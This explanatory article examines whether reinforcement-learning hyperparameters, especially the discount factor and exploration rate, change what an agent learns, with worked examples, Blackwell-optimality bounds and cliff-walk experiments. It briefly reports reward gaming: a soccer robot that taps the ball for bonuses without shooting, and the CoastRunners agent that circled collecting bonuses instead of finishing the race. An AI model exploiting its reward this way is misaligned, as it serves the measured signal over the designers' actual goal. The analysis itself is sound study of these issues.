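# Whether hyperparameters change what a reinforcement-learning agent learns

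## What a reinforcement-learning agent optimises, and where hyperparameters enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Before training starts, someone has to choose settings such as how much the agent corrects its estimates after each experience, how often it tries an action at random, and how much a late reward counts compared with an early one. Practitioners call these settings hyperparameters to distinguish them from the parameters that training adjusts.

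Many hyperparameters affect only how efficiently an agent learns. A badly chosen learning rate, for example, makes training slow or erratic but does not change which behaviour is best. Other hyperparameters do change which behaviour is best, so two agents with different settings could train on the same rewards without error and still learn to do different things. The best-known example is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards.

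### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with five parts: the possible states, the actions available to the agent, the transition probabilities, the rewards, and the probability of starting in each state. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) depends only on the current state and action. This is called the Markov property, and it means the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

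*Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8* (Andreadis and Herrmann, 2025) uses an example from a 1993 paper by A. Schwartz, in which an agent in an office can go either to a nearby printer for a modest reward or to a distant mail room for a better one. The states are positions in the building and the actions are moves.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The notation π(a | s) stands for the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return G adds them up:

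G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, what matters is the return on average. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Many algorithms work with a close relative, the Q-value, which fixes the first action as well:

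Q^π(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

An optimal policy is one whose expected return is at least as high as that of every other policy, from every state. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. The return is calculated using γ, so changing γ can change which policies are optimal.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

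In a task without an end, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. It then can't rank policies, because rewards of 1 per step and 2 per step both add up to infinity. Discounting with γ below 1 keeps the sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This value is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of future steps that noticeably affect the sum.

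| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer. A reward's weight falls gradually with delay. A reward exactly one horizon away keeps a little over a third of its weight, so a large enough reward beyond the horizon can still determine what the agent should do.

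Zhao gives a simple case in which discounting changes the goal. An agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a target and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the direct route and a detour both earn a return of 1. With γ strictly between 0 and 1, each extra step reduces the return, so only the quickest routes are optimal. In the office example, the agent does better by going to the printer when γ is low and to the mail room when γ is high.

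### Whether γ belongs to the problem or to the algorithm

Researchers disagree on whether the discount factor γ belongs in the definition of the MDP. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, includes it with the states and rewards, and so does *Calculus on MDPs* (2022). Zhao's five-part definition does not include it, and neither does the one in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses a separate "evaluation discount factor" to specify which values the agent should estimate.

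Andreadis and Herrmann ask their students at the University of Edinburgh whether the discount factor γ is part of the MDP or a hyperparameter, and their model answer is "arguably, both". They point out that Richard Bellman's original 1957 definition of an MDP has no discount factor. But γ affects which policy is optimal, so an MDP without it does not fully specify what the agent should achieve. Some work also shows that an agent can perform better in deployment if it trains with a different γ from the one that defines its task, and the γ used in training is then a hyperparameter like any other.

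*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that researchers have begun to treat the discount factor γ as a hyperparameter of the optimisation, even though the standard MDP includes it. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), a study of agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans, picked γ by grid search along with its other hyperparameters, and gives 0.9 to 0.99 as the standard range in the field. Zhao thinks the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but concedes that the distinction between task and hyperparameter is less clear with neural networks, because a γ below 1 tends to make training much more stable even when the real objective involves no discounting.

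Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) go furthest in *Reward Centering*, where they study continuing tasks, which never end, and take the goal to be the average reward per step. The discount factor γ is then "not part of the problem but an algorithm parameter". The argument is that when a policy runs forever and its discounted return is averaged over all steps, each reward counts once at full weight, once with weight γ, once with weight γ², and so on, for a total weight of 1/(1−γ). The average discounted return is therefore the average reward divided by 1−γ. This factor is the same for every policy, so γ cannot affect their ranking.

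Instead of this average, ordinary discounted algorithms try to maximise the discounted return from each state separately, and γ does affect how policies rank by that return. Somebody who cares about average reward but trains with a low γ may get a policy with a poor average reward, and more training will not fix it.

### A test for any setting

That last point suggests a way around the dispute, which is to ask whether the algorithm's answer would still depend on the setting given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If it would, the setting is an objective setting. Otherwise, it is a solver setting. This test gives the same result whether one writes γ into the problem or into the configuration file.

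Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, shows how it goes. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, and the learning rate η (eta) says how much of the gap to close. In this line η and γ look like two numbers of the same kind. Now let learning run to its end. The table stops moving when the bracket averages to zero, that is, when

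Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate η has dropped out because it multiplied the whole bracket, and any multiple of zero is zero, but the discount factor γ remains. Provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable pace, Q-learning converges to the same table however the engineer set η. Changing γ changes the table and sometimes the best action. By the test, η is a solver setting and γ is an objective setting.

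An objective setting is one that can change the optimal policies in some tasks and over some range of values. It need not do so in every task. For example, moving γ from 0.99 to 0.995 may leave all the best actions unchanged.

### Solver settings that decide the outcome anyway

Third, because real runs have limited data, a setting can determine which of several solutions a run reaches without changing the objective. The starting values in the Q-table can have this effect. In a task where the agent has to find a goal, it must reach the goal by chance at least once before it can learn the way there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, recalls that if the starting values are below the true ones, the first visit to the goal may take time exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values make untried actions look attractive,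 and in a deterministic environment they reduce this to polynomial time.

In the office, an agent with low starting values that finds the printer first may keep going back to it. If it rarely explores, training may end before it finds the mail room, even when the mail room is the better choice under the objective. Learning rates can cause a similar problem. Andreadis and Herrmann discuss R-learning, a relative of Q-learning that optimises average reward and has two learning rates, and warn that a bad ratio between the two can trap the agent in a suboptimal cycle.

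When somebody alters a setting and the agent starts going to the printer, it looks from the outside as if the agent's goal has changed. If the setting is part of the solver, longer training or more exploration should remove the difference. If the setting changed the objective, they will only make the agent go to the printer more reliably.

One setting can also play more than one role. γ regularly does, because it changes the goal and, when high, also makes learning harder. In the office example, Q-learning takes longer as γ grows. Naik and colleagues show one reason with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the agent earns 3 for moving from A to B and nothing elsewhere. At γ = 0.8 the values of the three states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The agent needs the differences between these values to choose actions, and those differences have hardly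 changed. But the values now share an offset of about 100, and a small relative error in estimating it can be larger than the differences.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports the same tension in an experiment. Its agents learned to control a genetic algorithm on OneMax, a toy problem where the goal is to turn every bit in a string into a one. With two of the three reward functions studied, higher discount factors gave better policies, especially on strings of 100 bits or more, but also made learning less stable. To combine better policies with stable learning, *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggests starting with a low discount factor and raising it to its final value during training. The final value then defines the agent's goal, and the lower values before it help the search.

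### Two changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does not change the goal of an agent that maximises the plain discounted return. If the constant is 10, every return becomes ten times as large, and so does the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking. Even with a positive constant, the ranking can change if the objective also contains a term that does not grow with the rewards, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

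Adding a constant to every reward is less safe because it can change which policy is best. In a task that never ends, the constant adds the same amount to every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same, although Naik and colleagues found that standard methods learn much worse after such a shift. In a task with episodes of varying length, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

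The other harmless change is a special kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide the agent. Shaping goes wrong easily. Give a soccer robot a bonus for each touch of the ball, and the best policy may be to stand there tapping the ball and never shoot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a guess at how promising the state is. On each move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

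F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the bonuses contribute this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens between each later pair of neighbouring brackets. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma adds a condition, which is usually met by setting the potential to zero in every terminal state. Every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, this preserves the whole ordering of policies, not just which one is best.

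For the soccer robot, let the potential be 1 at the ball and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Walking up to the ball gives a reward of 0.9. Walking away on the next step gives −1, discounted to −0.9, so the round trip adds up to zero. If the robot instead stays at the ball forever, it gets −0.1 per step. The discounted sum of those rewards is also −0.9, so the total is again zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus on transitions may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

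Potential-based shaping is a solver setting. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, a Q-learner with the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one without the bonus whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential, Φ(s). The two also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. The potential therefore brings the same risks as any other choice of initial values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the potential can affect the speed of learning, even though it does not change the optimal policy.

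The bonuses cancel only if the γ in the bonus is the same as the γ in the return. If the designer of the soccer robot leaves γ out of the bonus, writing it as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent still discounts at 0.9, then walking up to the ball adds 1, walking away subtracts 0.9 after discounting, and each lap produces a net gain of 0.1. Anyone who tunes γ therefore has to change it in the shaping formula too.

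## How the discount factor decides between two routes

Suppose an agent has a single choice to make. It can take a reward of 1 now, or it can set off on a longer route that pays 2 after five steps. Either way, no further rewards follow. The early reward is worth 1 whatever γ is, and the late reward is worth 2γ⁵. They tie when 2γ⁵ = 1, which gives

γ = 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.871

The agent should take the reward of 1 if γ is below 0.871 and the late reward of 2 if γ is above it. The late reward is worth 2 × 0.328 = 0.655 at γ = 0.8 and 2 × 0.590 = 1.181 at γ = 0.9. The agent has nothing to explore or estimate, so more training would not make it choose the late reward at γ = 0.8.

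At γ = 0.8, the effective horizon is exactly five steps, the same as the delay before the late reward. Even so, the late reward is worth less than a reward of 1 available now. It would have to be slightly larger than 3 to be worth more.

### A small reward nearby and a large one far away

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies a version in which the rewards never stop. The agent starts in a place where it can stay and collect a small reward r at every step. D steps away is a place where it can collect a larger reward R at every step, and there is nothing in between. Staying is worth r/(1−γ), and walking is worth γ^D R/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so walking is better when

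γ > (r/R)^(1/D)

With r = 1, R = 2 and D = 5 this is 0.871 again. The table gives the threshold for some longer walks.

| Distance to the larger reward | Twice as large | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.871 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| 100 steps | 0.9931 | 0.9772 | 0.9550 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9993 | 0.9977 | 0.9954 |

A γ of 0.99 is too low for an agent to prefer a doubled reward 100 steps away, but easily high enough for it to prefer a tenfold one. For long walks, the effective horizon at which the agent's preference switches is roughly the length of the walk, D, divided by the natural logarithm of the reward ratio, R/r. The agent therefore needs a horizon about 1.4 times as long as the walk to prefer a doubled reward, but only about a fifth as long to prefer a hundredfold one.

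Calculating the threshold requires r, R and D. Denis shows that knowing only two of them is not enough, because for any γ someone chooses, there is a problem that matches the two known values but needs a higher γ. For example, if they know both rewards but not the length of the walk, the walk could be long enough to make their γ too low.

Knowing the threshold does not guarantee success either, because the two policies are nearly equal in value just above it. Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm proven likely to find a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best one. In the test problem the threshold was about 0.847. With γ less than 10⁻¹⁰ above it and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs settled on the small reward after about 26 billion samples each. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the large reward, but took about 100 billion samples. Even at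 0.85 the policies differed in value by only about 0.0025, far less than the tolerance, so the small-reward policy would also have satisfied the guarantee.

Denis also applies the idea to CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained by OpenAI drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. OpenAI blamed the reward function. Denis suggests that a low γ could also explain the circling. That explanation works only if finishing the race yields more reward in the long run than circling, as the far reward does in Denis's corridor. If the bonuses keep coming and finishing is rewarded only once, raising γ makes circling more attractive.

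### A choice that switches twice

It is tempting to conclude that a low γ favours one route, a high γ favours the other, and there is one threshold in between. That holds for the examples so far but not in general. Let route A pay 4 now and 10 after two steps, and let route B pay 13 after one step. Then A is worth 4 + 10γ² and B is worth 13γ. They tie when

10γ² − 13γ + 4 = 0

which has the solutions γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

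| γ | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.60 | 5.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.50 | tie |
| 0.65 | 8.23 | 8.45 | B |
| 0.8 | 10.40 | 10.40 | tie |
| 0.9 | 12.10 | 11.70 | A |

Route A's reward is 4 higher than B's at the first step, 13 lower at the second and 10 higher at the third. When γ is very low, only the first difference matters. As γ rises, the second difference starts to matter before the third because it comes a step earlier. When γ is near 1, all three count almost in full, and A is better because its rewards total 14 and B's total 13.

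Someone who tried only 0.4 and 0.9 would see the agent choose route A both times and might well conclude that γ doesn't matter in this task. A finer grid of values makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that for any even-length list of discount factors, however long or closely spaced, there is a two-action problem whose best action switches at every value on the list. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately. The other leads down a corridor with a different reward at each step, so its value is a polynomial in γ, and the designer picks the rewards so that this polynomial crosses 1 exactly at the listed values.

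For two fixed streams of rewards, Descartes' rule of signs, a standard result about polynomials, limits how often the preferred stream can switch as the discount factor changes. There can be at most as many switches as there are sign changes in the step-by-step differences between the streams, ignoring zeros. For routes A and B the differences are 4, −13 and 10. The sign changes twice, so there are at most two switches.

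If one route is ahead or level at every step, the sign never changes and γ makes no difference. It is even enough for the route to be ahead in its running total. Compare a route that pays 3 and then 1 with one that pays 1 and then 2. The differences are 2 and −1, so the first route loses ground on the second step, but its lead is still 2 − γ, which is positive for every γ up to 1. In general, if d₀, d₁, d₂, … are the differences and Dₜ is their running total after step t, then

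d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + … = (1−γ)(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

If no running total is negative, the right-hand side can't be negative either.

The layout of a task can also make γ irrelevant, whatever the rewards. If every available move leads to a state with the same onward moves, the agent's choice affects only the next reward, so it should take the move with the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a criterion for deterministic tasks with rewards attached to states. Some choice of rewards makes γ matter if and only if at least one move from some state opens up a state that another move from there does not. Most deterministic tasks meet this criterion easily.

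### Why the number of switches is finite

Descartes' rule works for two fixed routes, but a policy in a larger task may loop forever and meet chance events along the way. If the task has finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy still switches only a finite number of times as the discount factor changes.

Fix a policy. Let r be the list of its expected rewards, one per state, and let P be the table of its transition probabilities. Its values V satisfy

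V = r + γPV, or (I − γP)V = r

where I is the identity matrix. This is a set of ordinary linear equations, one per state. Cramer's rule, a textbook formula for solving such equations, gives each value as one determinant divided by another, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. So the value of a state is a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials. In the three-state loop that pays 3 once per lap, for example, the value of the state just before the reward is 3/(1−γ³).

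The difference between two policies' values is then a rational function as well. It is zero either for every γ or at finitely many values of γ, because a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots. There are also finitely many deterministic policies; ten states with four actions each give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Since each pair of policies can change order only finitely many times, the best policy can change only finitely many times as γ goes from 0 to 1.

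*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives an upper limit on how many different sets of optimal policies there can be as the discount factor changes. It uses a 1968 result by Lippman: in a task with n states, the better of two patterns of state visits can switch at most 2n + 1 times. Multiplying this number by the number of pairs of patterns for each starting state, then adding up the results over all starting states, gives the limit.

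The argument depends on the agent maximising an expected sum. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) study agents whose objective also accounts for risk, so a steady reward and a gamble with the same average are no longer equivalent. For such an agent, the best discounted policy may depend on how many steps have passed. There are infinitely many such policies, so the counting argument above no longer works. Pitera and Stettner use other methods to establish a weaker link between discounted and average-reward policies.

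### Smallwood's intervals, and inferring γ from behaviour

In 1966 Richard Smallwood showed that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. He also showed that the policies in neighbouring intervals can be chosen to differ in only one state. At the boundary, the two policies have the same value from every state. If the best action changes in two states at exactly the same γ, the list of intervals includes one of zero length between the two changes.

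In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi use this result to work backwards from an agent's complete policy and a full description of its task to the values of γ that would make that policy optimal. They call this discount factor elicitation. In the task with routes A and B, an agent that takes B must have a γ between 0.5 and 0.8. An agent that takes A may have a γ of at most 0.5 or at least 0.8, and its behaviour in this task isn't enough to tell which.

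Because neighbouring policies differ in one state, the algorithm only needs to compare the observed policy with those that change a single action. With ten states and four actions, there are 30 of these, whereas comparing it with every other policy would mean about a million comparisons and would take too long in all but tiny tasks. For each of the 30, the algorithm solves a polynomial equation to find the discount factors at which the two policies tie, and keeps those at which the observed policy is optimal. It then sorts these values and tests whether the policy is optimal halfway between each neighbouring pair and at one point beyond the last. The answer can be several separate intervals, as it is for route A.

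Knowing γ helps predict what the agent will do in another task. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also give a two-player game in which the best move depends on whether the opponent is short-sighted. The method requires that the rewards are known and that the agent behaves optimally. An agent that hasn't finished learning could look as if it had a different γ, although an extension covers policies that are only close to optimal.

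### Blackwell optimality and average reward

Because there are finitely many switches, one of them is the last before γ reaches 1. A policy that is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. In the example with two switches, route A is Blackwell-optimal. In Denis's corridor, walking to the larger reward is.

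The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It is 0.8 for routes A and B, and (r/R)^(1/D) in the corridor. Above the threshold, changing γ does not affect which policies are optimal.

The same threshold appears in the training of language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a model that earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer, discounted for each step it spends reasoning. Above the threshold, the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. Below it, a quick guess can be better. In one of the paper's small examples, a careful policy is always right and needs three steps, or four with probability q, while a hasty policy answers in two steps and is right with probability p. The careful policy is better when γ(1 − q + qγ) > p. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, γ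 must be above about 0.932.

Blackwell optimality is closely related to the average reward per step, which is also called the gain. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out the connection with an expansion that goes back to Blackwell. For γ close to 1, the value of a policy from a given state is

V = g/(1−γ) + h + (a remainder that goes to zero)

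Here g is the average reward and h, known as the bias, measures how much the policy earns at the start compared with its long-run average. As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit. A policy with a higher average reward therefore has a higher discounted value once γ is close enough to 1, so every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes average reward.

The reverse is not true, because rewards within a finite stretch of time don't affect the long-run average. Routes A and B both stop giving rewards after a few steps, so their average reward is zero and the criterion can't separate them. Discounting with a γ near 1 does separate them, through the bias, which here equals the total reward: 14 for A and 13 for B. Policies can also tie on bias. Dewanto and Gallagher show two policies that both collect a total reward of 2 but with different timing, and only one of them is Blackwell-optimal.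 In 1969 Arthur Veinott arranged these criteria in a sequence that starts with average reward, then bias, and continues through increasingly fine tie-breakers to Blackwell optimality, the strictest.

### A trap in the definition

The threshold could instead be defined as the point from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal all the way to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a γ above that point does not always give a Blackwell-optimal policy. They point out that earlier work, including that of Dewanto and Gallagher, often suggests it does.

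Their counterexample has three actions with these values:

- Action 1: 1
- Action 2: 6γ − 8γ²
- Action 3: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

Action 2 is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. Action 1 is always optimal from 1/2 onwards, so the threshold for action 1 is 1/2. But the value of action 3 peaks at 1 when γ = 3/4, where it ties with action 1, so a program that solves the problem with γ = 3/4 may return action 3. Action 3 is not Blackwell-optimal, because its value falls to 8/9 as γ approaches 1. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 3/4.

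Above a Blackwell-optimal policy's threshold, a policy that isn't Blackwell-optimal can tie with it only at isolated values of γ, because two rational functions that agree over an interval agree everywhere. An agent that calculates values exactly can therefore choose the wrong policy only at those points. A learning agent can also be misled by near-ties. The value of action 3 is 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)², which is within 0.01 of the best value for every γ from 0.675 to 0.825. An agent whose estimates are off by that much could choose action 3 anywhere in this range.

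### How high γ may have to be

In principle, an ordinary discounted algorithm can find an optimal policy for average reward if γ is set above the Blackwell threshold. But nobody knows the threshold in advance, so this method requires a value of γ that is guaranteed to be high enough.

In 2009 Andersson and Miltersen derived such a guarantee for a class of games that includes MDPs. Grand-Clément and Petrik later derived another, for every finite MDP with rational rewards and probabilities. They used the fact that the threshold is a root of a polynomial. Multiplying through by the denominators makes its coefficients whole numbers, and number theory limits how close together the roots of such a polynomial can be. Since 1 is also a root, the threshold must be at least a certain distance from 1. But that distance can be tiny. For a task with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1 and probabilities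 in multiples of a tenth, their formula gives a γ within about 10⁻⁵⁵⁰ of 1.

In October 2026 Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improved this enormously. Like Smallwood, they compare only policies that differ in one state, which leads to simpler polynomials with smaller coefficients. Their bounds use three numbers: n is the number of states, W is the largest size of a reward, with all rewards whole numbers, and M is the common denominator of the probabilities. They state the results in terms of the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, which is practically the same as 1−γ when γ is close to 1. The interest rate at the threshold is always at least

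1 / (4W · M^(n−1) · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 items, rounded down. For the ten-state task, with W = 1 and M = 10, C is 462 and the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Any γ closer to 1 than that is certain to be high enough.

They also show that no guarantee can be much better, by constructing tasks in which the threshold interest rate is at most

1 / ((2W−1) · M^(n−1))

With the same numbers, this is 10⁻⁹. Their paper frames the task as minimising costs. In terms of rewards, the agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or accept a reward of −1 to make an attempt. The attempt requires nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If it gets all nine, it earns 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds one time in a billion, and the discounted value of success is about equal to the effective horizon, so trying is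 worthwhile only if the horizon is about a billion steps or more. As γ approaches 1, trying becomes optimal, because an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed.

A γ that high is of little use to an agent that learns from experience. Allamigeon and colleagues mention methods whose need for data grows with the cube of the effective horizon, here a factor of 10²⁷. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning also have no value between roughly 0.99999994 and 1, so a γ of 1 − 10⁻⁹ is rounded to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that even at lower values of γ, limited precision can hide the small differences between a Blackwell-optimal policy and one that is optimal only for average reward. They recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

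The problem is easier when the rewards and probabilities are known exactly. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that even with their extreme γ, linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, because γ can be written with a moderate number of digits. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) describes an algorithm for deterministic two-player games that repeatedly solves the game and halves 1−γ until the policies are optimal for average reward. About 30 halvings lengthen the horizon from one step to a billion. The analysis is "smoothed" because it evaluates the algorithm on inputs that contain some random noise, rather than on the worst possible inputs.

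Tasks without chance events also have much lower thresholds. If M = 1 in the ten-state task, the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy for any γ above about 0.9995. For average reward alone, 0.9985 is enough. The horizon required to guarantee optimal average reward grows with the cube of the number of states, reaching about 670,000 steps for 100 states. Even without chance events, the Blackwell threshold can approach 1 faster than any fixed power of the number of states, and exactly how fast is still an open question.

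The Blackwell-optimal policy may not be desirable in the lottery. An agent that played for a million steps would pay about 900,000 and have less than one chance in a thousand of winning. For a run of that length, a γ below the threshold gives the better policy.

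## Cliff walking: discounting, exploration, resets and time limits

Settings other than the discount factor can also change which route an agent learns when some routes are dangerous. The standard example is the cliff walk from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It has to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and puts the agent back at the start.

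The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, for a return of −13. Only the agent's own actions move it, so an agent that makes no mistakes can walk along the edge safely. Sutton and Barto use γ = 1, but this route is optimal for any γ above 0.

They compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with an exploration rate ε (epsilon) of 0.1, so the agent picks a random action on 10% of its steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning learns the route along the edge, while SARSA learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. SARSA nevertheless collects more reward per episode during training, because the Q-learning agent's random actions sometimes take it over the cliff.

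### Why exploration changes what SARSA learns

SARSA's update is the same as Q-learning's, except that it uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which may be chosen at random, instead of the value of the best next action. The name stands for the five things in each update: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the agent moves to a cell on the edge, five moves from the goal. From there, going right is worth −5. Going up or left wastes two moves and is worth −7. Going down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for starting again. Q-learning always uses the −5. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, a SARSA agent takes the best action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so on average SARSA uses

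0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −7.8

The difference of 2.8 recurs at each cell along the edge. One row higher, a random step down lands on a safe cell, so exploration reduces the return much less. That path takes only two extra moves, so SARSA learns to follow it. The expected loss from falls shrinks as ε does, and a rough calculation suggests that SARSA would learn the edge path instead at an ε somewhat below 1%.

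More training at ε = 0.1 does not remove the difference. When SARSA's table stops changing, its values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ((1−ε) · best Q in s′ + ε · average Q in s′)]

The exploration rate ε still appears in this equation, but not in the corresponding equation for Q-learning. A fixed ε is therefore an objective setting for SARSA and a solver setting for Q-learning.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that SARSA with a fixed ε converges to the best policy among those that keep exploring at that rate. Their proof treats the random actions as part of the environment. This creates a different MDP, in effect a grid with a slippery floor, and SARSA finds the optimal policy for it. In their three-state example with γ = 0.9, exploration changes which action is better. Without exploration, the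 first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. If the agent explores on half its steps, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

SARSA also learns the route along the edge if ε falls to zero slowly enough. Singh and colleagues give the example of setting ε to a constant divided by the number of visits to the current state. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which ensures that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the constant were divided by the square of the number of visits, the sum would be finite, and the agent might stop trying an action while its estimate of that action's value was still wrong. If ε is zero from the beginning, SARSA and Q-learning make identical updates, and neither is guaranteed to find the best policy.

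The route along the edge is better if the agent stops exploring after training, but SARSA's route is better if the agent keeps making random moves.

### A larger cliff, with wind

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Policy Convergence in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2026) compares the discount factor with the reset rate in a windy version of the cliff walk. The reset rate is the probability, at each step, that the training program puts the agent back at the start, with everything it has learned intact.

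Their grid, WindyCliff, is 300 cells wide and 150 high. The start and the goal are 20 columns apart in the bottom row, and all the other cells in that row are cliff. Each step has a 0.5% chance of a gust that blows the agent down three cells. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −100 for a fall, which also returns the agent to the start. Ordinary moves have a reward of 0, so discounting is the agent's only reason to reach the goal quickly.

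Zhou and colleagues trained Q-learning agents 250 times for each combination of settings. After every 1,000 steps they tested what the agent had learned, with exploration and resets turned off. They also used the known probabilities to solve the task exactly and find the best path for each γ.

The exact solutions have shorter paths at higher discount factors (γ). Without resets, agents trained with γ from 0.5 to 0.98 learned at similar speeds but ended up with different paths, each matching the exact solution for its own γ. At γ = 0.98, agents with reset rates of 0, 0.0003 and 0.003 all ended up with paths of the same length, but those with resets got there sooner.

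### Why a short horizon leads to the safer path

A low γ makes the agent stay further from the cliff, even though short horizons are often associated with recklessness. This happens because the danger comes early in the walk and the reward comes at the end.

At γ = 0.99 the best path takes 28 steps: four up, 20 across and four down. The agent crosses four rows above the cliff, so a single gust leaves it one row above the cliff, and it falls only if another gust hits before it has climbed back up. The probability that gusts hit on both the 10th and 11th steps, for example, is 1 in 40,000. The table compares the expected loss from this accident with the value of reaching the goal on step 28, both discounted to the start.

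| γ | Value of reaching the goal | Expected cost of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000000075 | 0.0000024 |
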